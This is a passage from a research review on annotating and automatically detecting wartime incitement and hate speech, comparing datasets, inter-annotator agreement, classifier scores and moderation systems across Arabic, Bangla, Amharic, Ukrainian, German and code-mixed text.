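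Besides the anti-Asian, Amharic and Bangla studies, there is *When a Language Question Is at Stake* (Stetsenko, 2023), which built a Ukrainian corpus of wartime tweets to detect offensive language. The projects differ in almost every respect, so their kappas can't be used to rank them.

| Project | Labels | Annotators | Labelled texts | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues (English) | Violence-provoking or not; hateful or not | 120 people in the US and Canada who identified as Asian, three per post | 1,000 | 0.66 for violence-provoking, 0.72 for hateful |
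| Stetsenko (Ukrainian) | Four combinations of wording and meaning, merged into offensive or neutral | 15 volunteers at first, then two of them and the author | 2,043 | 0.38 at first, 0.81 at the end |
| Ayele and colleagues (Amharic) | Hate, offensive or normal; target; intensity from 1 to 5 | 11 native speakers, five per tweet | 8,258 | 0.49 |
| Tasnim and colleagues (Bangla) | Four kinds of target, each with four kinds of expression | Eight social scientists, a linguist and a psychologist | About 12,800 | Not reported |

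Verma and colleagues built their codebook for anti-Asian speech by adapting the Dangerous Speech Project's guide to real tweets. It covers explicit calls for violence and six indirect ways a post can provoke it. A post can compare people to insects or disease, blame a whole group for what some members did, or present the group as a mortal threat, so that attacking it looks like self-defence. It can also describe violence as inevitable, as a sign of good character, or as the way to a better future.

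Agreement on violence-provoking posts was lower among labellers who had not written the codebook. The two researchers who drafted it reached 0.78 on a pilot of 100 tweets, two outside graduate students reached 0.69 on the same tweets, and the paid annotators reached 0.66 on the main set. The paid annotators had to answer five practice posts correctly before starting, so some of their agreement comes from learning the researchers' definition.

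The kappa of 0.66 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own counts. A post counted as violence-provoking if at least two of its three annotators said so, and as not violence-provoking only if none did. Of the 1,000 posts, 246 were in the first group and 217 in the second, so exactly one annotator saw a provocation in each of the remaining 500 or more. With that many split votes, kappa could not be higher than about 0.27. Either the researchers calculated the 0.66 on other posts or one of the figures is wrong.

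Verma and colleagues left the posts the annotators disagreed on out of the classifier's training and test data, and added about 1,800 posts from an earlier dataset to the harmless class. The classifier's F1 of 0.69 therefore comes from the clearer cases. It understandably confused violence-provoking posts with merely hateful ones, since the two kinds didn't differ measurably in sentiment, emotional words or swearing. For example, one post said that Asians "need to pay" for the pandemic, and another that the country should have closed its borders to them in time. The annotators saw a provocation only in the first, but the model flagged both. The models date from before 2025, so the scores are out of date, but disputed labels would also be a problem for a newer model.

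The codebook's indirect forms should carry over well to war, since claims that the enemy is about to exterminate us are common in wartime. Its exclusion of countries doesn't carry over, and the choice of annotators doesn't carry over simply. Verma and colleagues could use annotators from the targeted community because there was only one. In a war, each side is a target of the other's comments, so the same principle would require annotators from both. The study also had no comparison group of non-Asian annotators, so it can't show how much difference the choice made.

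Stetsenko collected Ukrainian tweets posted between September 2022 and March 2023 with hashtags such as #StandWithUkraine and #RussiaIsATerroristState. Annotators judged wording and meaning separately, because a tweet can contain swearing without offending anyone, and a polite one can be a threat. Agreement was low even after Stetsenko merged the four labels into two. In one example from the paper, only 31% of the annotators recognised that a tweet was neutral in meaning.

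The later rise in kappa from 0.38 to 0.81 is weak evidence that Ukrainians agree on what is offensive. Stetsenko and two trained linguists, who had already agreed fairly well with each other (a kappa of 0.625), replaced the 15 volunteers. A model trained on the first 300 tweets suggested labels for the next 700, and the three annotators checked its suggestions, which tends to make annotators agree more. For the last 1,043 tweets, they checked only those the model had scored between 0.40 and 0.55, and the model alone labeled the rest.

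The method spared people from reading a great deal of upsetting material, which was one of its aims. But the labels cover offensive language in general, so profanity counts alongside calls for violence. The paper recorded where annotators lived but doesn't compare the seven living in Ukraine with the eight living abroad, and it mentions no Russian annotators. Stetsenko concedes that even trained annotators bring bias and emotion to judging tweets about an ongoing war.

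Ayele and colleagues collected Amharic tweets over 15 months from January 2022, a period that included the last part of the war in Tigray. All five annotators chose the same category for only 39% of the tweets, and agreement was lowest on the offensive ones. The researchers argue that hatefulness is a matter of degree, so annotators also rated the intensity of each hateful or offensive tweet from 1 to 5.

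They then averaged the five ratings for each tweet, counting "normal" as 0, and matched the averages for hate to stages from an existing theory of how hate speech escalates:

| Average hate rating | Stage | Share of tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Early warning | 72% |
| 3 to below 4 | Dehumanisation | 17% |
| 4 to 5 | Violence and incitement | 11% |

A scale like this is useful for deciding what a moderator should read first. A model's predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.80, and its errors tended to be small.

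The names of the stages are less reliable, because annotators rated how hateful a tweet was, not whether it called for violence. All five gave the tweet about "the terrorist Oromo-led government" a 4, which places it under violence and incitement, although it doesn't urge anyone to do anything. A polite proposal to expel a minority might get a 2. Averaging also hides disagreement. If two people rate a tweet 5 and three call it normal, it scores 2.0, the same as a tweet that everyone found mildly hateful. The tweet that divided annotators may well be more interesting to someone monitoring for early signs of violence.

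**Bangla communal violence.** Tasnim and colleagues label a comment's target separately from what the comment does. The target can be a religious group, an ethnic group, another kind of community, such as people from one district, or none of these. The comment can insult, express hatred or a wish to exclude, accuse or stereotype, or threaten harm. The four target categories and four kinds of expression combine into 16 subtypes, and one comment can belong to several. The team chose not to rank the kinds of expression because a vicious insult can be more aggressive than a vague threat. Ayele and colleagues, by contrast, assume in their stages that kinds of expression can be ranked.

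The class nearest to incitement is "repression". It covers wanting to hurt people, encouraging others to do so, and asking God or a state to do it. This definition suits wartime use because many people call on an army to attack and few offer to do it themselves.

Two people labelled each comment, and an expert settled their differences. A psychologist then checked each annotator's work for subjectivity, and a panel validated the result. Some annotators came from communities that suffer such violence, though the authors acknowledge that not every targeted group was represented. They describe these checks in detail but report no kappa, so readers can't tell how often the annotators initially disagreed.

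The detailed labels also left few examples in some categories. Of the comments, 517 (about 4%) contained repression, and 62 attacked communities in the "other" class. A model available at the time had a macro-F1 of 36.6% on the four kinds of target and 18.5% on the 16 subtypes, and it found none of the comments in the "other" class. The authors hadn't tuned the model, so this is a weak test of the framework. The results still suggest that a team with a limited budget would do better to label many threats than to divide a few into subtypes.

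### Does an annotator's side change the label?

Most research on how annotators' identity affects their labels uses peacetime data. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) finds that people have a mild tendency to see more hate in posts attacking their own group than others see in the same posts, though not in every group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), about communities that reclaim slurs, cites earlier work that trained models on the same texts labelled by different groups of annotators. The models' performance varied with the annotators' first language, age and education.

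The closest evidence from a live conflict comes from Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*. In May 2021, three days after a ceasefire ended eleven days of fighting between Israel and Hamas, they began asking Arab Facebook users for posts that the platform had deleted. They received 448 usable posts, 82% of them about the conflict. Ten Arab annotators then judged each post against Facebook's published rules and by their own opinion. In about 60% of the judgements, the annotators found that the post broke no rule, and in 71% they saw no need to remove it.

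This shows a wide gap between Arab readers and Facebook, but not how much of it comes from nationality. People probably sent in the deletions they found most unfair. The researchers recruited them through one author's Facebook account during a campaign against the company, and 93% of them called Facebook highly biased. There were no annotators from Israel or from a country with little stake in the conflict. Magdy and colleagues disclose that two of them sympathise with the Palestinians and the third is neutral.

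None of these studies gave the same wartime comments to people from both sides and compared their labels. FIGNEWS comes closest because several teams labelled the same posts, but differences between teams could come from their guidelines as easily as from their politics. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a design that would be a good starting point for a test. Annotators rate ambiguous posts for harm, explain each rating in at least 50 words, and say how relevant their identity felt. One group thinks about its background before labelling, while the other reports it only afterwards. The authors chose posts on which background is most likely to matter, so they treat any effect as an upper bound. Using this procedure with annotators from two countries at war would show how much their side affects their labels, and how much reminding them of it changes those labels.

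### Language models as annotators

Language models now do much of the labelling. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* uses GPT-5.2 to label comments for relevance, content, framing, sentiment, and stance towards each country, while people check samples. Two human coders agreed on stance towards India for about 72% of 250 comments, or 0.54 after correcting for chance. The model's agreement with the coders' labels was 0.83. Results for stance towards Pakistan were similar.

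The two coders disagreed so often that some of the labels used to check the model are close to arbitrary, so this result doesn't mean that the model understands the conflict better than they do. The sample also included more of the rare categories than a random one would, which made it a harder test for both the model and the coders. More importantly, stance is easier to judge than incitement. "I support India" and "bomb Lahore" both favour India, but only the second incites hostility.

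Still, there is a strong case for using models, because they can label millions of comments cheaply and spare people from reading accounts of atrocities all day. *Institutional Floors and Partisan Lenses* (2026), on reactions to political violence in France and the United States, suggests that a language model without special training may suit such discussions better than word lists, which can carry one culture's assumptions into another language.

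Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, tested two small models, LLaMA 3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, with seven definitions of hate speech from platforms, laws and theory. Changing the definition made little difference to overall performance. Whichever definition they had, the models generally handled explicit hate correctly and failed on cases that depended on context. These models are well behind the best current ones, and the test didn't use conflict data, but the result suggests that a better definition alone won't fix the errors on context-dependent cases.

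If one model labels a whole dataset, its consistency could be mistaken for agreement, because there would be no second opinion to show which comments are disputed. It would mislabel "the wonderful ones" the same way every time. Human annotators from the conflict would have to check the model regularly, especially after a major attack, when new slang appears.

### One definition or several perspectives

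Some researchers write one detailed definition and train every annotator to apply it. Tonneau and colleagues did this for a sample of one day's tweets on Twitter. Their 36 annotators, three for each language or country, had to follow long guidelines instead of their own opinions. The three who labeled each tweet all agreed 93.4% of the time, but this is less impressive because hate speech made up under 1% of the tweets and most of the others were easy to label.

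A fixed definition has advantages in a war. A user whose comment is removed can look up the rule. Researchers can compare one month or crisis with another without wondering whether the annotators changed their minds. A fixed definition also protects people whom the majority would happily see attacked. "Good. Now the next town" is a call to bomb Tessians even if nine out of ten Arlanders think it's fair comment.

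The drawback is that someone has to write the definition, and annotators then apply that person's view of the conflict. People can also read the same written rule differently. Magdy and colleagues' annotators used Facebook's published standards to judge posts it had deleted, and found that most broke no rule.

Other researchers treat disagreement as information. *Institutional Floors and Partisan Lenses* argues that annotators from different countries may disagree about political violence because their norms really differ, and that forcing one answer could erase the most interesting result. Newer methods keep every annotator's vote. *IYKYK* describes models that represent each annotator separately, use their demographic details, or adjust their confidence to match how people's votes divide. Most datasets don't allow these methods. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 48 datasets settled disagreements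 by simple majority and nine discarded the disputed texts, which removes the hardest cases from both training and testing.

Cheboi and colleagues had their annotators in Sudan and Kenya meet to discuss disputed posts and explain their reasoning, and many annotators called these meetings the most valuable part of the project. The resulting Sudanese classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.67 on posts from the war, compared with 0.61 for the better of two general Arabic hate-speech models. Some of that lead arises because the same group of annotators labelled both the training and test posts. In Kenya, where the team was detecting polarisation, an existing model scored slightly higher than theirs. Discussion also produces a single agreed label, so later users of the data can't see who objected.

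Keeping every perspective is expensive because each side needs enough annotators for its votes to be reliable. It can also be dangerous, because a project has to record its annotators' ethnicity or politics to compare the sides, and in a civil war such a list could get people killed. Someone still has to decide whose view counts when a platform chooses whether to delete a comment.

For incitement, it is probably better to use a fixed definition and keep every annotator's vote. Annotators could answer narrow questions, such as whether a comment urges or praises violence and whether its target is a government, an army or a people. Whether the comment should stay online is a separate question. Magdy and colleagues' annotators sometimes thought that a post broke Facebook's rules but should have been left up.

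## How accurate are classifiers on the conflict they were built for?

Few researchers have trained and tested a classifier on incitement itself. Those who have usually report a macro-F1 between 0.60 and 0.76 on held-out comments from the same collection as the training data. The scores aren't comparable across projects, because each used its own definition of incitement and mix of comments, but they still help show what each method can do and where it fails.

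### Four kinds of method

The simplest method is a word list. Alshehri and colleagues wrote an unusually careful one for Arabic before they trained any classifier. All three are native speakers. They listed 57 verbs that can mean physical harm, such as "kill", "burn" and "slaughter", and used them to make 286 phrases in which "I" or "we" threatens "you". They searched Twitter for these phrases for two weeks and collected 2.8 million tweets. They labelled 5,011 of the tweets and judged only 1,375 dangerous, so a program that flagged every match would be right about 27% of the time. The same words also appear in harmless tweets, as when sports fans write that their team will "slaughter" its rivals or friends tease each other.

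Nobody checked tweets without a listed phrase, so the list's recall is unknown. It would probably be very low for wartime incitement, because the phrases only cover threats by the writer to act in person. They would miss "Wipe Tessia off the map", which contains no "I" or "you".

N-gram models give weights to words and short word sequences, as the 2019 hope-speech classifier did. *BLP-2023 Task 1* (Saha, Junaed and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that allows a fair comparison with newer methods, in which 27 teams sorted Bangla YouTube comments into direct violence, passive violence and non-violence. One team's paper, *BanglaNLP at BLP-2023 Task 1* (Saha and Nanda, 2023), reports scores on the development set, the labelled comments that teams use to choose between models. The team's best word-frequency model had a macro-F1 of 0.53, while four fine-tuned language models scored between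 0.60 and 0.72 with the same training comments. The best of these reached 0.75 after the team added machine-made paraphrases.

Most threats appear once or never in the 2,700 training comments, so a word-frequency model has little to learn from. A pretrained model has already learned from other text that "burn it down" and "set fire to it" are close in meaning. This pretraining may matter more than the type of model. The seventh-place team used an older kind of neural network but first trained its word representations on 3.8 million unlabelled Facebook and YouTube comments, and it finished about two points behind the winner.

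More reading doesn't help a fine-tuned model with context outside the comment, or with mistakes in its labels.

A team could prompt a large language model on the first day of a war, before anyone has labelled a comment, and include a definition of incitement, the date and the latest slang in the prompt. This approach wasn't yet good enough in the Bangla competition. Raihan, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *nlpBDpatriots at BLP-2023 Task 1*, tried GPT-3.5 among other models, but their best result, a score of 0.74 and sixth place, came from a two-step system of fine-tuned models that first separated violent comments from the rest. Prompted models have improved a great deal since, though their answers can depend on the wording of the prompt and some refuse to process the worst comments.

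### Results on Arabic, Bangla and German comments

Besides the Arabic tweets and the Bangla competition, two recent projects address similar problems. *How Effectively Can BERT Models Interpret Context* (Khondoker, Taufik et al., 2025) covers Bengali comments about communal violence. *Hate Speech and Sentiment of YouTube Video Comments* (Hofmann, Sommermann et al., 2025) uses labelled German comments on the Israel–Palestine conflict.

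| Project | Labelled data | Class balance | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alshehri and colleagues, Arabic, 2020 | 5,011 tweets | 27% dangerous | 0.60 |
| Bangla competition, 2023 | 6,046 YouTube comments | 13% direct violence, 34% passive, 53% neither | 0.76 |
| Khondoker and colleagues, Bengali, 2025 | About 14,600 comments | 35% violent before the team added more | 0.63 |
| Hofmann and colleagues, German, 2025 | 944 real comments and 2,000 translated test sentences | 65% of the real comments hateful | 0.74 |

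The winning model for detecting threats in Arabic tweets scored only 59.60%, but the test was hard. Every tweet contained a threat phrase, so the model had to separate real threats from jokes, which a word list couldn't do. The model was a version of BERT, an early pretrained language model, with extra training on emotions, and it beat plain BERT by less than a point. Adding a dataset of offensive tweets to the training data lowered the score to 54%, perhaps because those tweets contain mostly insults and few threats.

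Alshehri and colleagues report 78% accuracy for this model and an average recall of about 60% over the two classes, but one of the published figures must be wrong. Their baseline implies that 59% of the test tweets were in the larger class, and a classifier with that recall could then get at most 67% right. Most of the tweets are personal threats, although a few sound like wartime incitement, such as one promising that "the war will begin" and that the writer's side will burn the traitors.

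The Bangla data is the best test of incitement so far, because the comments responded to nine real outbreaks of violence in Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. In BLP-2023 Task 1, the winning team, DeepBlueAI, had a macro-F1 of 0.76044, and the runner-up had 0.76041. Page, Mangalvedhekar and colleagues (2023), in *Mavericks at BLP-2023 Task 1*, came tenth with 0.737, and Saha and Nanda came 23rd with 0.681. The organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned BanglaBERT model, scored 0.711.

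The winner's F1 varied widely by class, from 87% on non-violence to 73% on passive violence and 68% on direct violence, which covers explicit threats such as "The shop should be set on fire". It found 171 of the 201 direct threats in the test set but also flagged about 130 other comments as direct threats, for a precision of 57%. Direct threats made up a tenth of the test set. If they were 2% of comments and the error rates stayed the same, only about one in five direct-threat flags would be correct.

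Passive violence is harder to interpret because the class includes both justifications of violence, which are incitement, and ordinary abuse, such as the organisers' example of a comment telling people to stop acting as brokers for the government. Anyone who wanted only incitement would have to split the class by hand.

Scores also fell between the development set and the final test, although both came from the same nine incidents. All five of Page and colleagues' models lost between three and eight points, and BanglaBERT dropped from 0.791 to 0.733. The share of direct-violence comments was 15% in the development set and 10% in the final test, which lowers precision. Teams had also chosen their models and settings using the development set, which inflated their scores on it. A vote among the five models scored 0.737, barely better than BanglaBERT alone.

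**Bengali communal violence.** Khondoker and colleagues reached a macro-F1 of 0.63 on comments labelled by Tasnim and colleagues. That score averages the labelling project's four target categories and leaves out the non-violent class, which is usually the easiest and raises the average in the Bangla competition. It therefore mainly measures whether a model can tell who is under attack, since an insult to Hindus and a call to kill Hindus fall in the same category.

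Their first model scored 0.35 and, as in the earlier study, found none of the attacks on "other" communities, because there were so few to learn from. Automatic paraphrasing helped only a little because the software garbled the meaning. For example, it turned a comment that Bengalis are good at arguing into one that they are good at war. The team then used a BanglaBERT model to pick likely candidates from a large pool of comments and labelled 1,794 of them by hand. The best single model reached 0.60, and a vote among five models reached 0.63.

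Some of this gain may be illusory, because the team appears to have added the new comments before splitting the data, which would put many of them in the test set. A BanglaBERT model had selected these comments as communal violence, so another BanglaBERT model would naturally be more likely to classify them correctly. Still, the gain suggests that a few hundred real examples of a rare class help more than a bigger model, since BanglaBERT Large scored only 0.51 with the same added data.

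**German comments on the war in Gaza.** Hofmann and colleagues collected comments from German news channels on YouTube between 2 October and 20 November 2023, a period that includes the Hamas attack of 7 October. They counted vulgar and profane comments as hate speech, so their classifier doesn't measure incitement. It was a unigram model, which counts single words, and it classified 74% of the test comments correctly. The abstract gives the size of the dataset as 4,983 comments, but this seems to count the 944 real comments twice, once for hate and once for the side they supported. The rest were 2,000 sentences translated from an English test suite and 1,095 that the team generated with GPT-4. About two thirds of the hate speech data was artificial, and much of the test data probably was too.

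The team then ran the classifier on all the comments it collected and reported that 40.4% were hateful under videos from public broadcasters and 31.6% under those from private channels. But the classifier wrongly flagged 29% of the harmless comments in the test, so it would flag 29% of comments even under a video with no hateful ones. Correcting for the errors in the test gives about 24% and 6%. These estimates are reliable only if the classifier has the same error rates on real comments as on translated sentences.

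### Images from the war in Ukraine

People also spread incitement in pictures. A photograph of a burnt-out Tessian village with the caption "Spring cleaning" celebrates an attack, though the caption alone is harmless and the photograph alone could come from a news report. Bhandari, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *CrisisHateMM*, collected 4,723 images with English text about the Russia–Ukraine war from Twitter, Facebook and Reddit, and labelled 2,665 of them as hateful. Classifiers that used both image and text beat those that used only one. Sahin, Kucukkaya and colleagues (2023), in *ARC-NLP at Multimodal Hate Speech Event Detection 2023*, entered a competition on such images and combined several models with information about grammar and named people and places.

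The dataset's guidelines define hate more broadly than attacks on protected identities, and include personal abuse as well as incitement and glorifying violence. Of the hateful images, 1,027 targeted individuals, often leaders such as Putin and Zelensky, and 984 targeted organisations such as NATO. Only 417, about 16%, targeted a community such as Russians or Ukrainians. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising insults to Putin and still be useless for finding calls to attack civilians.

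The balance of hateful and non-hateful posts in CrisisHateMM is also unnatural. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) describes an earlier collection of 5,680 tweets with pictures about the same war. Of those, 13% were hateful, compared with 56% in CrisisHateMM. The difference comes from how the two teams searched for, filtered and labelled posts, and it would change the precision of any classifier moved from one collection to the other.

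### What large language models have changed

Most of the models behind these scores are small and several years old. Researchers now more often prompt or fine-tune a large language model. Nobody seems to have published results for the strongest 2026 models on the Arabic or Bangla test sets.

Fine-tuning still seems to help when there is enough labelled data. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested models on reports from ACLED, a database of political violence, instead of comments. The models sorted 1,000 reports from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into six categories, such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. Four small open models, with three to seven billion parameters, got between 62% and 79% right from instructions. Muki and Owolabi also fine-tuned two models on about 81,000 ACLED reports, and these got between 94% and 97% right. Comments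 would be harder to classify, because commenters use slang and sarcasm while ACLED's staff write factual summaries.

The prompted models' errors also leaned in one direction. One of them, Gemma, labelled 18% of battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. Adding phrases that made one side sound illegitimate changed up to 67% of a model's answers for Cameroon and 34% for Nigeria. Fine-tuning almost removed this sensitivity to wording, but not the bias between the sides. In Nigeria, the models treated state forces as legitimate 36.5% more often than non-state groups in the same tactical situation. A comment classifier with the same bias might flag comments that cheer for the rebels but not those that cheer for the army.

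Models can also lean differently. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) compared how BERT, Gemini and DeepSeek rated BBC and Guardian coverage of the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. DeepSeek consistently placed the coverage further to the left than the other two did. The study used news articles rather than comments, and without correct ratings to compare against, it is unclear which model was biased.

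An operator can create bias by changing the prompt. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), two larger models were prompted to answer as a left-leaning or right-leaning person, and each became better at detecting hate against its assigned side than hate against the other. The study covered American-style party politics rather than war, but a wartime government that ran its own moderation system could get the same effect by adding a sentence about patriotism to the prompt.

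Safety training may make models better at classifying hate speech. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026), models with more safety training got 69.0% of hate-speech cases right, against 64.1% for "uncensored" models, and political personas swayed them less. All the models failed on irony and were overconfident, so a platform should check a model's stated confidence before using it as a threshold. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that marking a speaker's ethnicity could reverse a model's hate-speech decision, though less often in larger models. Neither study used conflict data.

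### Seven systems, the same sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested whether seven moderation systems agree on the same text, using more than 1.3 million artificial English sentences. Most had the form "All [group] are [hateful phrase]", with "some" in place of "all" in half of them. The sentences covered 125 groups, and many ended with a call to exclude or harm the group. The systems were OpenAI's and Mistral's dedicated moderation services, Google's Perspective, and four general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

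The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences about Christians, the averages ranged from 0.588 to 0.970. The systems agreed most on sexual orientation, gender and race, and least on interest groups, education and class.

Comparing raw scores exaggerates the disagreement between systems because each uses its own scale. OpenAI's service flagged sentences above about 0.40 and Mistral's only above about 0.63, so a score of 0.5 leads to removal under one and not the other. But the yes-or-no decisions also differed. Claude and GPT-4o called a sentence hateful at lower scores than Mistral Large and DeepSeek did, and the cut-off varied with the group the sentence mentioned.

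Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs. For someone monitoring a war, these refusals are worse than random gaps because they remove the most hateful comments from the count, which makes the discussion look calmer than it was.

The study measures disagreement between the systems, not their accuracy, because nobody labelled the sentences by hand. It also doesn't separate incitement from other hate. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's summary of the study, *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems with human judgements and examining whether calls to violence change the results. Developers have since replaced several of these models, and the newer ones may agree with each other more. Even so, a platform that switches supplier in the middle of a war could change its rules without meaning to.

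### Why scores fall on ordinary posts

Tonneau and colleagues labelled 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Their results show how much testing on academic datasets overstates the performance of public classifiers, and how the gap varies by language and country. The tweets contain general hate speech and are not conflict data.

Ranking tweets at random would give an average precision about equal to the prevalence, so 10% is much better than chance when 0.4% of tweets are hateful. The table gives the best system for each sample, which was Perspective for all but the German and Nigerian tweets.

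| Sample | Hateful tweets | Average precision, academic datasets | Average precision, random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | under 2% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | 0.4% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| French | under 2% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| German | 1.0% | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Portuguese | under 2% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | under 2% | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Turkish | under 2% | 31.4% | 6.5% |
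| India | 1.7% | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 31.6% | 9.1% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 65.7% | 30.9% |
| United States | 0.5% | 58.9% | 12.3% |

Every score was lower on random tweets, but the size of the drop varied widely. Even for India, the best case, F1 did not exceed 47% at any threshold. The Kenyan figure is based on only 31 hateful tweets, so it could easily be several points off.

India's average precision is four times that of English, but that may be because hate speech was more common in the Indian sample. In both samples, average precision is about 25 times the prevalence of hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues offer another explanation. Scores were higher where the targets of hate speech in academic datasets matched those in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data made no significant difference. Hatred of political groups was common in the tweets but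 rare in the datasets, and the classifiers missed it disproportionately often. This could matter a good deal in a war, when many targets are governments, parties and armies.

The classifiers scored 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short sentences that researchers wrote to test known difficulties. Hofmann and colleagues also translated sentences like these for their training data. A high score on such sentences is weak evidence of how well the classifiers would perform on a live platform.

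Human reviewers can make up for some of the errors. To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, moderators would have to read at least 10% of everything posted, which was 5.1 million English tweets for that one day. If they read 1%, they would catch between 20% and 40% in most samples. The test covered only public models from 2024 or earlier, and its two large language models were small, with eight billion parameters each. Platforms also have private models, user reports and account histories, so they can probably do better.

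### What classifiers miss and what they wrongly flag

Implied threats are the hardest to detect. All 27 teams in the Bangla competition misclassified the same 72 of the 2,016 test comments, and all 72 were violent. In one, the commenter told anyone who spoke badly of the Qur'an "See you in the field". The words aren't violent, but a Bangla speaker would recognise a challenge to fight. Saha and Nanda's model also labelled as non-violent a comment that Hindus should be "sized" properly, which is Bangla slang for beating people into line.

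Single words also mislead the classifiers. The Bangla word *bichar* can mean judgement, trial or justice, and it appears in comments from all three classes. Under one video, someone wondered how helpless a father must be to speak as he did, and asked God to judge. The annotators labelled this expression of grief non-violent. "I will judge riotous dogs like you" is a direct threat, and all the teams' models misclassified it. In a third comment, someone complained that there had been no justice in Bangladesh since 2008. The annotators labelled this passive violence and Saha and Nanda's model labelled it non-violent. The model's label seems more defensible.

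Metaphor can mislead the annotators too. A Bengali proverb about inviting disaster speaks of digging a canal and letting in a crocodile. One commenter wrote a version in which the canal brings in Rohingyas. The annotators found no violence in the comment, but Khondoker and colleagues' model classed it as an attack on an ethnic group with a score of 0.94, and the researchers judged the model correct. They reviewed 300 of their best model's apparent errors and found that 54 (18%) had wrong or doubtful labels, so labelling problems explain part of the gap between 0.63 and a perfect score.

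False alarms are often posts that discuss hate rather than express it. One of the harmless tweets that Tonneau and colleagues' classifiers scored highest asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". The writer was quoting an insult, as a journalist or critic might, and removing such posts silences people who object to the hate. For this reason, Bhandari and colleagues' guidelines class factual reporting as harmless, but a classifier has to learn the distinction from hateful and harmless examples that contain the same offensive words.

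A classifier can also flag a comment just because it names a group. Fasching and Lelkes included friendly sentences about each group, and Mistral's moderation service scored some of those about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them about 0.02. A system that reacts to names would work poorly in a war, when news reports and prayers for peace also name the combatants. Hofmann and colleagues warn that moderators need to look carefully at short comments such as "free Palestine". Their word-counting model can't do this, because it gives the phrase the same score under a video about a peace march as under one about a massacre.

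## What do code-mixing, dialect and scarce data do to detection?

Most of the classifiers described so far worked on comments that researchers had already sorted by language. In many conflicts that sorting is hard, because people switch languages within a comment (code-mixing or code-switching) and write romanised text, meaning Hindi, Tigrinya or another language typed in Latin letters instead of its usual script. Many wars also take place where people speak low-resource languages, which have little labelled data and few language-processing tools.

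### Telling the languages apart

Sorting comments by language matters because annotators can read only some of the languages and most tools handle one at a time. Palakodety and colleagues compared several sorting methods on 200 comments from the 2019 India–Pakistan crisis. Of these, 52.5% were in romanised Hindi, 46.5% in English and 1% (two comments) in Hindi's usual script, Devanagari. "Romanised Hindi" here includes Urdu, because the two are forms of the same language and neither the annotators nor the software could tell them apart in Latin letters.

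One of the tools, fastText's popular free language identifier, supports 174 languages but had an accuracy of only 0.48. It recognised all the English and Devanagari comments but only about 1% of the romanised Hindi ones, most of which it labelled as English. Limiting its choices to the languages in the collection didn't help. If a team had used it to select English comments, 45% of the comments selected would not have been English. A romanised Hindi call to bomb Lahore would contain hardly any words that an English classifier was trained on, so the classifier would probably miss it.

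Google's commercial tool reached 0.96. The researchers' own method reached 0.99 and needs almost no labelling:

1. Remove the punctuation and split each comment into words at the spaces.
2. Train word embeddings on the whole collection, with all the languages mixed together. The program gives each word a list of 100 numbers and adjusts them until they help to predict the words around it.
3. Scale each word's list to the same length and average the lists in a comment, which gives one list for the comment.
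4. Group the comments with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each comment to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its comments, and repeats until the groups settle. A standard rule of thumb gave k = 3.
5. Read ten comments from each group and name the group after the main language. In every group, at least eight of the ten were in the same language.
6. Give any new comment the language of the nearest centre.

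The method works because Hindi words mostly appear beside other Hindi words, so predicting a word's neighbours separates the languages without anyone labelling them. It beat Google's tool by only about six comments out of 200, which is too few to show which is better. Its advantage is that one person has to read only about 30 comments, so a team could use it for a language that commercial tools don't support.

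It still assigns a single language to each comment, even one that is half English and half Hindi. The authors also concede that splitting at spaces rules out some languages. Burmese is one, since it is traditionally written without spaces between words.

A distinctive script isn't always enough to identify a tweet's language. Yimam, Ayele and Biemann (2019), in *Analysis of the Ethiopic Twitter Dataset for Abusive Speech in Amharic*, collected tweets in the Ge'ez (Ethiopic) script, which Amharic shares with Tigrinya. They had to compare the tweets with existing texts in each language to keep only the Amharic ones. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025), in *AfriHate*, labelled tweets in 15 African languages and found that existing language identification tools often failed on them, largely because of code-mixing and because people write some of the languages in more than one script. They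 trained their own language identifier and asked annotators to reject tweets in the wrong language.

### When a word has several spellings

Romanised Hindi has no standard spelling. In the 2019 comments, people wrote *aman*, the word for peace, as "aman", "amaan" and "amun". They also spelled the English word "liar" as "lier" 32% of the time. One commenter wrote "thankyou pakusta for hiumaniti no war aman ssnti kayam kare", which means roughly "Thank you, Pakistan, for humanity; let peace prevail."

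A program that counts words treats three spellings of a word as three unrelated words. If the training comments contain "aman" forty times and "amun" twice, the program can learn a useful weight for "aman" but almost nothing about "amun". Word lists have the same weakness, since somebody has to think of each spelling of each slur. People can also invent new spellings to get past a filter.

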